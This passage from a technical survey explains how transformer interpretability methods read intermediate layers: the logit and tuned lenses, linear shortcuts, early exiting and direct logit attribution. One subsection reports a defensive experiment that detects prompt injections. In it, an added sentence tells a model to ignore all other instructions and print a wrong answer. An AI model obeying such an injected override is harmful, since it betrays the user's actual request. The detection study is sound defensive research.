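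Outliers can also make the lens's prediction look much less certain, because they increase the divisor in the normalization step. Suppose a vector has 1,600 entries of size 1, and a single entry is raised to 100. The divisor grows by a factor of 2.7, which shrinks every other entry to 37% of its former value. If the outlier favours no token, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 1.49, 0.74 and 0.37. The ranking stays the same, but the top token's probability falls from 84% to 55%.

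Such side effects seem to be minor at the last layer, where the model itself applies the normalization. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed sentences from prompts and separated the direct change in the final vector from the effect of the new divisor. The divisor's effect was small for the pair of models they plot. This result doesn't extend to middle layers, because the difference in size between a middle-layer vector and a final one can be much larger than the change caused by removing a sentence.

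GPT-2's normalization adds constants that favour some tokens regardless of what the vector contains. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a correlation of 0.66 between the resulting constant term in the logits and the logarithm of token frequency. Removing this term worsened the lens's rank score at layer 0 from 43 to 910. Some of what looks like an early guess in GPT-2 is therefore a fixed preference for common tokens.

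### Open models of 2025 and 2026

On more recent models, the plain lens works mostly in the late layers. Billa tested it on prompts with one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," and "Paris is the capital of". On Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five types of prompt and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. This fits Lys and colleagues' finding that the same model switches from the current token to the next around layer 17. At the lens's best layer, accuracy ranged from 28% for capitals to 71% for sequences. These scores understate how well the lens matches the model, because the model often gave a wrong answer. When the model was right, the lens scored between 47% and 95%. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have 28 to 32 layers, accuracy peaked at layer 25 or later.

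Earlier layers may contain information that the lens misses. Billa placed a small trained network between each layer and the output step, and at layer 5 this network completed 91% of the sequences correctly. But like any trained probe, it may have learned part of the task itself. On capitals, it scored 100%, while the model scored only 60%.

Billa's interventions are harder to dismiss because they show that the lens's failure at the middle layer reflects something about the model. Adding a direction that separates one answer from the others changed the model's output when it was added at late layers, but not at the middle layer, where the lens's accuracy was zero. If the answer is present at that layer, it is in a form that this simple edit can't use. A trained linear correction made the first correct readings appear only two to five layers earlier, so a change of basis explains only part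 of the delay.

Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, tried the harder task of recovering intermediate concepts, such as the linking fact in a multi-step question, that may never appear in the output. On five models from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, the logit lens ranked the concept among the top ten tokens 14% to 23% of the time, averaged over all layers. Their own method passes the vector through the remaining layers but blocks attention to other positions, so the result depends only on what the vector already contains. It scored 20% to 29%. The gap was much wider for images. On Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both images and text, the logit lens scored 21% and their method 55%. The model's own later layers can evidently decode much that a single matrix can't.

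More elaborate lenses don't always do better, though. The Jacobian lens, which corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers, scored below the plain lens on three of the five text models. But in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of tokens that Minerva-7B appears to encode but not output, the Jacobian lens found 25 cases in the later middle layers, compared with 21 for the plain lens, and two to three more than the plain lens elsewhere.

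Making a model's components easier to interpret doesn't remove the problem either. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a transformer whose internal units act as simple logical detectors. In the middle of the network, the units' outputs to the residual stream still couldn't be read with the plain lens, only with a trained correction for each layer.

For some purposes, the logit lens is more useful without a trained correction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the plain lens on relational reasoning tasks to measure how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. A trained correction would partly hide that distance.

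Some new architectures have no single vector to decode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that replace the ordinary residual connection with several parallel streams. Each layer takes a weighted combination of the streams as input and writes its output back to all of them, and a learned matrix mixes the streams between layers. *mHC* (2025), the DeepSeek paper that introduced this version, notes that unrestricted mixing destroys the property that lets a residual layer pass its input on unchanged. It restores this property by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Mixing then preserves the sum of the streams, so that sum is a natural candidate for decoding. But *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of such models, warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly.

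## Does training a translation for each layer give a better reading?

The logit lens leaves out everything that the remaining layers would add. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces those updates with a trained map for each layer. These maps can correct the bias towards certain tokens and the drift between layers that make the logit lens unreliable on some models. But some of what the tuned lens shows may come from the training of the maps, a problem the untrained logit lens avoids.

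### A constant and a change of basis

The logit lens treats the sum of the later updates as zero. The first change is to replace that zero with a constant vector $b_l$, learned separately for each layer, which can stand in for the average of those updates:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$$

A constant can't undo a rotation, so the next step is to multiply the vector by a learned matrix $A_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

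Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_l, b_l)$ the translator for layer $l$. The translator is an affine map, which means it multiplies a vector by the matrix $A_l$ and then adds the constant $b_l$. It can rotate, stretch and shift the vector but can't apply a non-linear function to it.

In the rotated version of the toy model, the state after layer 2 was (−0.9, 0.8), and the logit lens gave "Paris" only 3%. This matrix undoes the turn:

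$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The reading is now the same as in the original model, with "Paris" at 30%. Suppose layer 3 of the original model adds (1.0, −0.7) on every prompt. If $b_2$ is set to this value, the vector becomes (1.8, 0.2) and "Paris" rises to 80%, which is the model's final output.

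The matrix is necessary because no single constant works for every prompt. On this prompt, adding (2.7, −0.6) to the rotated state would give the final state. But if the unrotated state after layer 2 on a second prompt is (−0.6, 1.5), the rotated state is (−1.5, −0.6) and the final state is (0.4, 0.8), so the constant would have to be (1.9, 1.4). Together, $A_2$ and $b_2$ fit both prompts exactly.

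Training chooses $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_l$:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q_l(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The model's weights stay fixed during training. Each translator starts as the identity map, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens before training. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in all. A full set of translators took them less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

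Keeping the model's unembedding matrix leaves far fewer weights to train. For the largest GPT-2, 48 translators have about 123 million weights in total, compared with 3.9 billion for 48 separate probes. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new output matrix also took considerably more steps and often led to worse predictions.

### Why the lens imitates the model and not the text

One alternative is to train each translator on the token that actually comes next in the text. When GPT-2 read "175" in the GPT-3 abstract, it predicted a comma, but the next token was "billion". Training on the text would reward a translator for extracting "billion" from a middle layer even if GPT-2 never does so. The lens would then show the predictions of a somewhat better model than GPT-2.

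In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They also built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels and keeping that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can only solve this task by identifying the word and memorizing its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

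A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Without the control task, the two would look equally good, but the second could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer was more selective by 5.4 points. The first layer may have scored higher only because word identity is easier to read there.

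*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" a single label, though it can be a noun or a verb in real text, so the best possible solution is pure memorization and the task looks nothing like language. The paper proposes comparing the information in a representation before and after applying some function to it. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent.

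Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

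Belinkov argues that what a probe finds can differ from what the model uses because the two are trained separately, for different tasks. He describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every example in the model's training data had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations.

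Using the model's own output as the target answers part of this criticism, because a translator can't lower its training loss by predicting the text better than the model does. But it can still lower its loss by predicting output that the model only computes in later layers. The vector after layer 1 identifies the current token, so a translator could learn that the model usually ends up predicting "Obama" after "Barack", whether or not layer 1 has begun to compute that prediction.

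One of Belrose and colleagues' own experiments shows that a trained lens can raise the similarity of decoded tokens even when the weights are shuffled. They used both lenses to decode weight vectors from a small model in EleutherAI's open Pythia family, and scored how similar in meaning the top tokens were. For the vectors that feed-forward neurons write to the residual stream, the score was 0.080 with the logit lens and 0.163 with the tuned lens. When they shuffled the weights at random, the scores were 0.069 and 0.153. The tuned lens roughly doubled the score in both cases, and the real weights scored about 0.01 higher than the shuffled ones with either lens.

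### What does layer 2 "believe"?

In the toy model, the tuned lens gives "Paris" a probability of 80% at layer 2, while the logit lens, once the rotation is undone, gives it 30% from the same state. These can't both be what the model "believes" at layer 2, in the sense in which nostalgebraist spoke of what GPT "believes" after each step.

There is a reasonable case for 80%. Layer 3 adds the same vector whatever the prompt, so everything specific to the Eiffel Tower prompt is already present after layer 2. Leaving out the constant is like using a thermometer known to read five degrees low without correcting for it.

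On the other hand, layer 3 has not run yet, and stopping the model at layer 2 would not produce an 80% chance of "Paris". The translation can arrive at that figure by combining layer 2's state with what it learned in training about layer 3's usual effect. The documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software describes the output as the "best prediction that can be made" from the layer's representations. This is more careful than calling the output a belief, but it is only the best prediction an affine map can make from the vector at one position.

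The distinction matters more when the later layers do something other than add a constant. Suppose a direction in the state after layer 2 stands for the Eiffel Tower, and layer 3 responds to it by adding a direction for "Paris". If this response is roughly linear, $A_2$ can learn the same association, and the lens will display "Paris" before the model looks up the city at layer 3. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes a criticism that, in practice, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer in this way on prompts with unstated intermediate steps.

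A translator can't reproduce everything the later layers do. It has no access to other positions, so it can't perform an attention step, and it has no non-linearity. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives an example. If an attention head writes something that points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward block has processed it, the head gets a low score with either lens.

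Readings of the earliest layers raise a similar problem. Using the tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, compared with about a third of the model's final top guesses. They interpret this as the model making a statistical guess before it has enough context, and they report tests of the lens to support this interpretation.

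The training objective would produce a similar pattern even if a layer's vector contained nothing useful for predicting the output. The translator would then minimize its loss by ignoring the vector and returning a constant distribution $q$. The constant that minimizes $\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)]$ is the model's average output, in which common tokens have the highest probabilities. Frequent tokens in an early reading are therefore expected when a layer has little useful information, and are weak evidence that the layer itself promotes those tokens.

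### Perplexity and transfer

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability assigned to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the same uncertainty as an even choice among 20 tokens. They tested the lenses on models including GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia models of several sizes, using 16.4 million tokens per model. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It also had much lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B and substantially lower perplexity on BLOOM, whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer.

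A map that starts as the logit lens and is then trained on millions of tokens should beat the logit lens on similar text. Even so, the perplexity results show that an affine map is enough to recover a much better prediction than the logit lens gives. The middle layers of these models therefore held more usable information than their logit-lens readings suggested.

A less predictable test is whether a translator trained for one layer works on another. Belrose and colleagues tried this on Pythia 12B and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose above the translator's loss on its own layer. The increase was usually modest for neighbouring layers and tended to be larger for pairs of layers whose covariance matrices differed more (the rank correlation between covariance similarity and the increase was −0.78). This fits the idea of gradual drift. Translators from layers with the two outlier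 dimensions did worse on layers without them than translators transferred the other way.

Translators trained on a model also worked after the model was fine-tuned. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues applied LLaMA's translators to Vicuna, together with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the lens with LLaMA's translators diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of assistant conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning seems to have left the relevant encodings mostly intact in this case, though one pair of models can't establish that it generally does.

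Training doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) reports a test on four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The researchers trained one translator per layer on about 1.15 million image positions, following the 2023 recipe as closely as they could. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one combination and did worse on the other three. A likely reason is that the tuned lens is trained to imitate the model's next-token output, which at an image position may have little to do with what that part of the image shows.

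### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

A lens with low perplexity may still rely on information the model ignores, a worry Belinkov raised about probes. Belrose and colleagues addressed this worry with a method they call causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most influence the lens's predictions and then removes them from the model.

Removing a direction means replacing a vector's component along it with the average component over a dataset. For a direction $v$ of length one and an average state $\bar h$,

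$$r(h, v) = h + v v^\top (\bar h - h)$$

Setting the component to zero instead could give the network an input unlike any it normally receives. For example, if the component is always around 50, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero would disrupt them even though it carries no information about the particular text.

The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, which can be either the lens or the rest of the model, is the average change in output when $v$ is removed:

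$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

The procedure searches for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues ran this search on a batch of 131,072 tokens. They then removed each direction from the model's state at the same layer, at all positions at once, and ran the remaining layers.

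At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of directions were identical. A probe that relied on a spurious shortcut would have directions that influenced it strongly but influenced the model weakly, and the lens had none. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even the directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

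A lens and the model could depend on the same direction but respond to it in opposite ways, so Belrose and colleagues also checked whether an intervention that makes a token more likely under the lens makes it more likely in the model's output. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer, replaced the components along them with those from another text, and compared how the lens's and the model's output distributions changed. The changes agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and agreement improved with depth for both.

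These experiments answer the complaint that the lens might use irrelevant information, but they don't show when the model computes its answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, the translator and the model both use the direction for the tower, but the translator turns it into "Paris" immediately, while the model does so at layer 3. A lens could therefore pass both tests even if it gives an answer before the model has computed it.

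### Detecting prompt injections

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether prediction trajectories can reveal a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the input that overrides what the user wanted. They gave Pythia 12B nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice, with and without an added sentence telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability that the lens gave to every possible answer at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to normal trajectories and used them to score a mixture of new normal and injected prompts.

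The baseline uses no lens, only a statistical distance between the middle layer's vector and the vectors from normal prompts. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a random injected prompt gets a higher outlier score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. For each lens, the table gives the score of the better of the two detectors, which slightly favours the lenses.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline |
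|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens and the baseline were both perfect or nearly so on five tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the injection cut the model's accuracy from 72.8% to 31.7%, but the tuned lens detected it with an AUROC of only 0.73. The tuned lens beat the baseline on one task, ARC-Challenge, and did worse on two. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since the baseline uses one whole vector and the lens uses only a few numbers per layer but covers every layer.

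A detector could get even the perfect scores just by detecting that something had been added to the prompt, because all the attacks used the same wording and the normal prompts had no added sentence. These 2023 results come from one model and don't justify using the tuned lens as a defence.

A test on editing models also gave mixed results. Belrose and colleagues used each lens to find the 20 feed-forward neurons whose output vectors decoded to the most toxic words, then switched them off. In OPT-125M, the share of toxic responses fell from 50% to 43% when they used the logit lens and to 39% when they used the tuned lens. In four other small models, the edits did not significantly reduce the share of toxic responses.

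### Linear shortcuts between layers

In the same month as the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, described a simpler way to translate between layers. They collected pairs of vectors from the same position at two layers and fitted a matrix by least squares:

$$\min_A \sum_s \big\| A h_l^{(s)} - h_{l'}^{(s)} \big\|^2$$

Here $s$ runs over sentences, with one random position taken from each, and 9,000 sentences were enough for training. The target can be any later layer, and the translation has no constant term.

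Least squares penalizes errors in every direction of the final vector, including directions that hardly affect the prediction, and a few outlier dimensions can dominate the total. KL divergence penalizes an error only to the extent that it changes the output probabilities. But fitting a least-squares regression requires much less computation. Yom Din and colleagues leave a comparison of the two methods' accuracy to future work.

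On the 48-layer GPT-2, the shortcut's top token from an early layer matched the model's final top token 28% to 45% of the time. Until layer 44, its match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of decoding the vector directly. The gain was larger for BERT, where direct decoding failed almost completely in the first ten layers. For the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]", direct decoding at layer 12 gave "cyclist" and "emergencies". The shortcut gave "2009" and "2008", and BERT's own top answers were "september" and "november". In a manual check of 50 sentences, 85.4% of the shortcut's top five tokens fitted the sentence grammatically, compared with 52.8% for direct decoding.

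Yom Din and colleagues also replaced individual parts of each layer with linear maps. Replacing attention did the least damage, which is surprising because only attention brings in information from other positions. They speculate that the model gathers most of this information in the early layers. If so, a translator applied after those layers would lose little by seeing only one position.

The translation may not need a full-size matrix. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) proposes passing the vector through a bottleneck with 1% of its dimensions, which for the largest GPT-2 would mean 16 numbers instead of 1,600.

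### Reading several tokens ahead

A vector that predicts the next token may also carry information about later tokens. Pal, Sun and colleagues looked for this in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, in *Future Lens* (2023). After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They asked whether the vector at "in" already contains enough information to predict "York".

One of their methods extends the tuned lens with a linear map that uses the vector at "in" to estimate the final-layer vector at the following position. The unembedding matrix then decodes that estimate. Another method transplants the vector into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to "tell me more about" something, and lets the model continue. In the strongest version, the prompt consists of ten trained vectors instead of words. The table shows accuracy at each method's best layer.

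| Method | One token beyond the next | Two beyond | Three beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, ordinary prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The trained prompt did best with vectors from the middle layers, where it was more than twice as accurate as a method that predicts each token from the one before it.

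These percentages overstate how far ahead tokens can be predicted from the vector alone. The transplant methods also give the model the tokens in between, so when the target is "York", the model has already processed "New". That help accumulates, which probably explains why their accuracy doesn't collapse with distance as the linear map's does. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are likely to be easier than average. The comparison with a baseline that predicts each token from the previous one is better evidence that the vector contributes information.

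### Stopping early to save time

Engineers had a practical reason to decode middle layers before either lens existed. If the answer is ready at layer 6, running the later layers wastes time. In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) added a small classifier after every layer of BERT. They fine-tuned the model as usual, then froze it and trained the extra classifiers on the correct labels. At run time, the model stops at the first classifier whose prediction is confident enough, as measured by low entropy. On movie-review sentiment, this reduced running time by 40% and accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. On RTE, a small reasoning task, it reduced running time by 33% and accuracy by 3.2 points.

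Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, trained the model itself to support early stopping. Their system, CALM, uses a version of Google's T5 with eight layers in the part that generates text. The training loss is a weighted average of the losses at all eight layers, with weights proportional to the layer number, so the last layer counts for 22% and the first for 3%. All the layers share one output matrix, so training directly rewards the middle layers for being readable with that matrix, which GPT-2's training never did.

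When tokens stop at different layers, later tokens may need to attend to states that the model never computed. Schuster and colleagues copy the last available state upwards. To measure how this affects quality, they stopped each token at the first layer whose prediction matched the full model's. On news summaries, the model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its quality score fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. A real system has to estimate when to stop. With a rule based on the gap between the two most likely tokens, CALM ran up to about three times as fast as the full model while keeping the loss of quality within a limit set in advance.

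Savings are much smaller on a model not trained for early stopping. Yom Din and colleagues applied a similar rule to a 24-layer GPT-2 and required 95% agreement with its final predictions. Their linear shortcuts saved 3.3 layers per token, or 13.8%, while direct decoding saved 1.4 layers, or 5.9%. A shortcut that does some of the later layers' work is helpful for this purpose, even if its output reflects more than the layer it reads has computed, because the user wants the model's final answer sooner.

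Early stopping relies on easy examples needing fewer layers than hard ones. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to test this on ordinary models. They defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top guess stops changing, and compared it with the point in training when the model's answer to that example became fixed. Pythia 12B suits this comparison because its developers published 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints.

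Examples whose answers settled late in training also tended to settle in later layers. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. It was higher than with the logit lens on every task except RTE, MNLI and WinoGrande. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the logit lens gave −0.34 and the tuned lens 0.59, so the choice of lens reversed the conclusion. Both measures, in training and across layers, track when an answer stops changing, whether or not it is right. On QNLI, where the correlation was 0.41, the fully trained model was right only 53% of the time on a two-way choice.

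## Can the same decoding show which component produced a prediction?

A lens reading at layer 20 decodes the sum of everything the embedding and the first 20 layers have written to the residual stream, so it doesn't show which of them supplied "trumpet". Direct logit attribution addresses this by applying the model's output step to each component's output separately.

### Splitting the final logit

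Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors that add up to the final state $h_L$, namely the embedding and the output of every attention and feed-forward block. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so without normalization every logit would split into one term per component. Normalization gets in the way because it divides by the size of the whole state, $\sigma(h_L)$, which depends on all the components at once. The usual solution is to hold the divisor fixed at its value in the actual run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive the result for RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that divides by the root mean square and multiplies by learned factors $g$:

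$$z_t = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{w_t \cdot (g \odot c_k)}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

Here $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit. With GPT-2's LayerNorm, one also subtracts the mean from each $c_k$, and the logit includes a constant that doesn't come from any component.

In the toy model, which has no normalization, the split looks like this:

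| Source | Vector written | Paris | London | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and layer 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Layer 2 | (0.6, −0.1) | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Layer 3 | (1.0, −0.7) | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Total | (1.8, 0.2) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Under the logit lens, "Paris" still ranked third after layer 2, but the split shows that layer 2 raised "Paris" more than either of the two tokens ranked above it.

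Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so researchers usually compare a component's contributions to two tokens. Layer 3 adds 1.7 more to the logit for "Paris" than to the logit for "London". This is more than the final margin of 1.6 because "Paris" starts 0.8 behind in the first row.

The same arithmetic works for smaller parts, because an attention block's output is a sum over its heads and a feed-forward block's output is a sum over its neurons. But the choice of unit affects the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that counting whole attention heads instead of their 64 separate channels raises attention's apparent share of the prediction by two thirds.

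Researchers usually trace the method to Elhage and colleagues, who worked with very small transformers with attention but no feed-forward blocks. In a one-layer model, a head's direct contribution is essentially its whole effect, because no later component uses its output. In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can also affect the prediction through a second-layer head, as in the induction mechanism that could copy "plasma". The direct contribution doesn't include this indirect effect.

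### What feed-forward layers write

Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Leaving out constants, one can write such a block as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

where $k_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights, $f$ is the non-linear function and $v_i$ is the vector the neuron writes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron as a memory. The key $k_i$ detects a pattern in the text, and the value $v_i$ says what to add when the pattern occurs. Since $v_i$ is part of the weights, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a ranking of the vocabulary that doesn't depend on the prompt.

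They tested both halves of this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as the passage ending in "substitutes", while keys in upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows.

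For the values, they checked whether the top-ranked token matched the word that actually followed the key's strongest trigger. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose to 3.5%. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004% for this vocabulary, but the top token still rarely matches the next word. Some values match much more often. One neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its 50 strongest triggers, such as "owing in large".

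A value may promote a group of related words instead. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed annotators the top 30 tokens for values from every layer of the small GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model. The tokens for one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". Because people can find patterns in almost any list, the annotators also judged random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2, they assigned 37% of the tokens from real values to a concept, compared with 16% from random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The projection therefore finds more related tokens for real values than for random vectors, though most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept the annotators could name.

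Summing the neurons' outputs makes them harder to interpret. Not counting function words and punctuation, annotators could assign only 12% of the top tokens from whole feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 to a concept.

The 2022 study also tested whether these blocks work by promoting good candidates or by eliminating bad ones. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten largest neuron outputs in a block added an average of 1.3 to the logit of a token that was moving into first place to stay. They added an average of only 0.1 to the logit of a token that was losing first place, so that token fell mostly because its rivals rose. To test whether the decoded concepts affect the output, Geva and colleagues chose ten values whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high level. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5%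 to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When an automatic toxicity score chose the ten values instead of a person, the share fell only to 52.7%, so the effect depended heavily on which values were chosen.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used attribution to study why models sometimes produce a word that the prompt forbids. In the last layers, the feed-forward blocks added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit when the model failed and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention lowered it by only 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. The largest difference between the two cases was therefore in the feed-forward contribution.

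### Decoding weights without a prompt

A value vector is a row of a weight matrix, so decoding it requires no input text. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extends this to the model's other weights, translating them into the vocabulary and back with the embedding matrix and an approximate inverse. After fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the researchers projected the *changes* in its weights and got words that express opinions about films. In the same year, Millidge and Black decoded the singular vectors of weight matrices, which are the directions that a matrix stretches by fixed amounts. Many gave lists of related words.

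Such lists need a baseline, as the annotators' concepts did, because the tokens decoded from Belrose and colleagues' shuffled weights were almost as similar in meaning as those decoded from the real weights. A projected weight also shows only what a component would write if it were active. How often the component is active and whether later layers change its output depend on the text.

### The indirect-object circuit

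*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used decoding as one step in a much larger analysis of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, by 3.56 on average.

They first found the relevant attention heads by path patching rather than attribution. This intervention replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along paths that led to the logits without passing through any other head. Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers clearly raised the margin for "Mary", and two in the last two layers lowered it.

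Decoding then helped explain what these heads do. Wang and colleagues took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vectors of the two names. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the three helpful heads, that name was among the top five decoded tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers because they copy names.

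Copying doesn't explain why the name movers favor "Mary" over "John". Further patching identified four earlier heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These heads act mainly by changing other heads' attention, so a ranking by direct contribution would probably have missed them. They depend in turn on heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the original margin when the other heads' outputs are replaced by averages. It is still incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal had effects on the circuit and the whole model that differed by up to 3.09 logits.

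In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and more than 5,000 attention heads. They used attribution to pick candidate components, then patching to test them. Attribution scores every component from a single run per prompt, whereas patching takes a separate run for each component. On multiple-choice questions, 45 components accounted for 80% of all positive direct contributions to the correct letter. Patching in all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

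For individual components, however, the total effect followed the direct contribution "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct contribution suggested, because it passed information about the correct answer to later heads, which then selected the letter. The list would have omitted a head that did the same thing but made no direct contribution.

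Researchers still combine the two methods. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses attribution to show that some heads in a transformer that solves Sudoku-like puzzles lower the logits of digits already present in a given column. It then replaces those heads' outputs with averages to check that illegal digits become more likely.

### When later layers change the result

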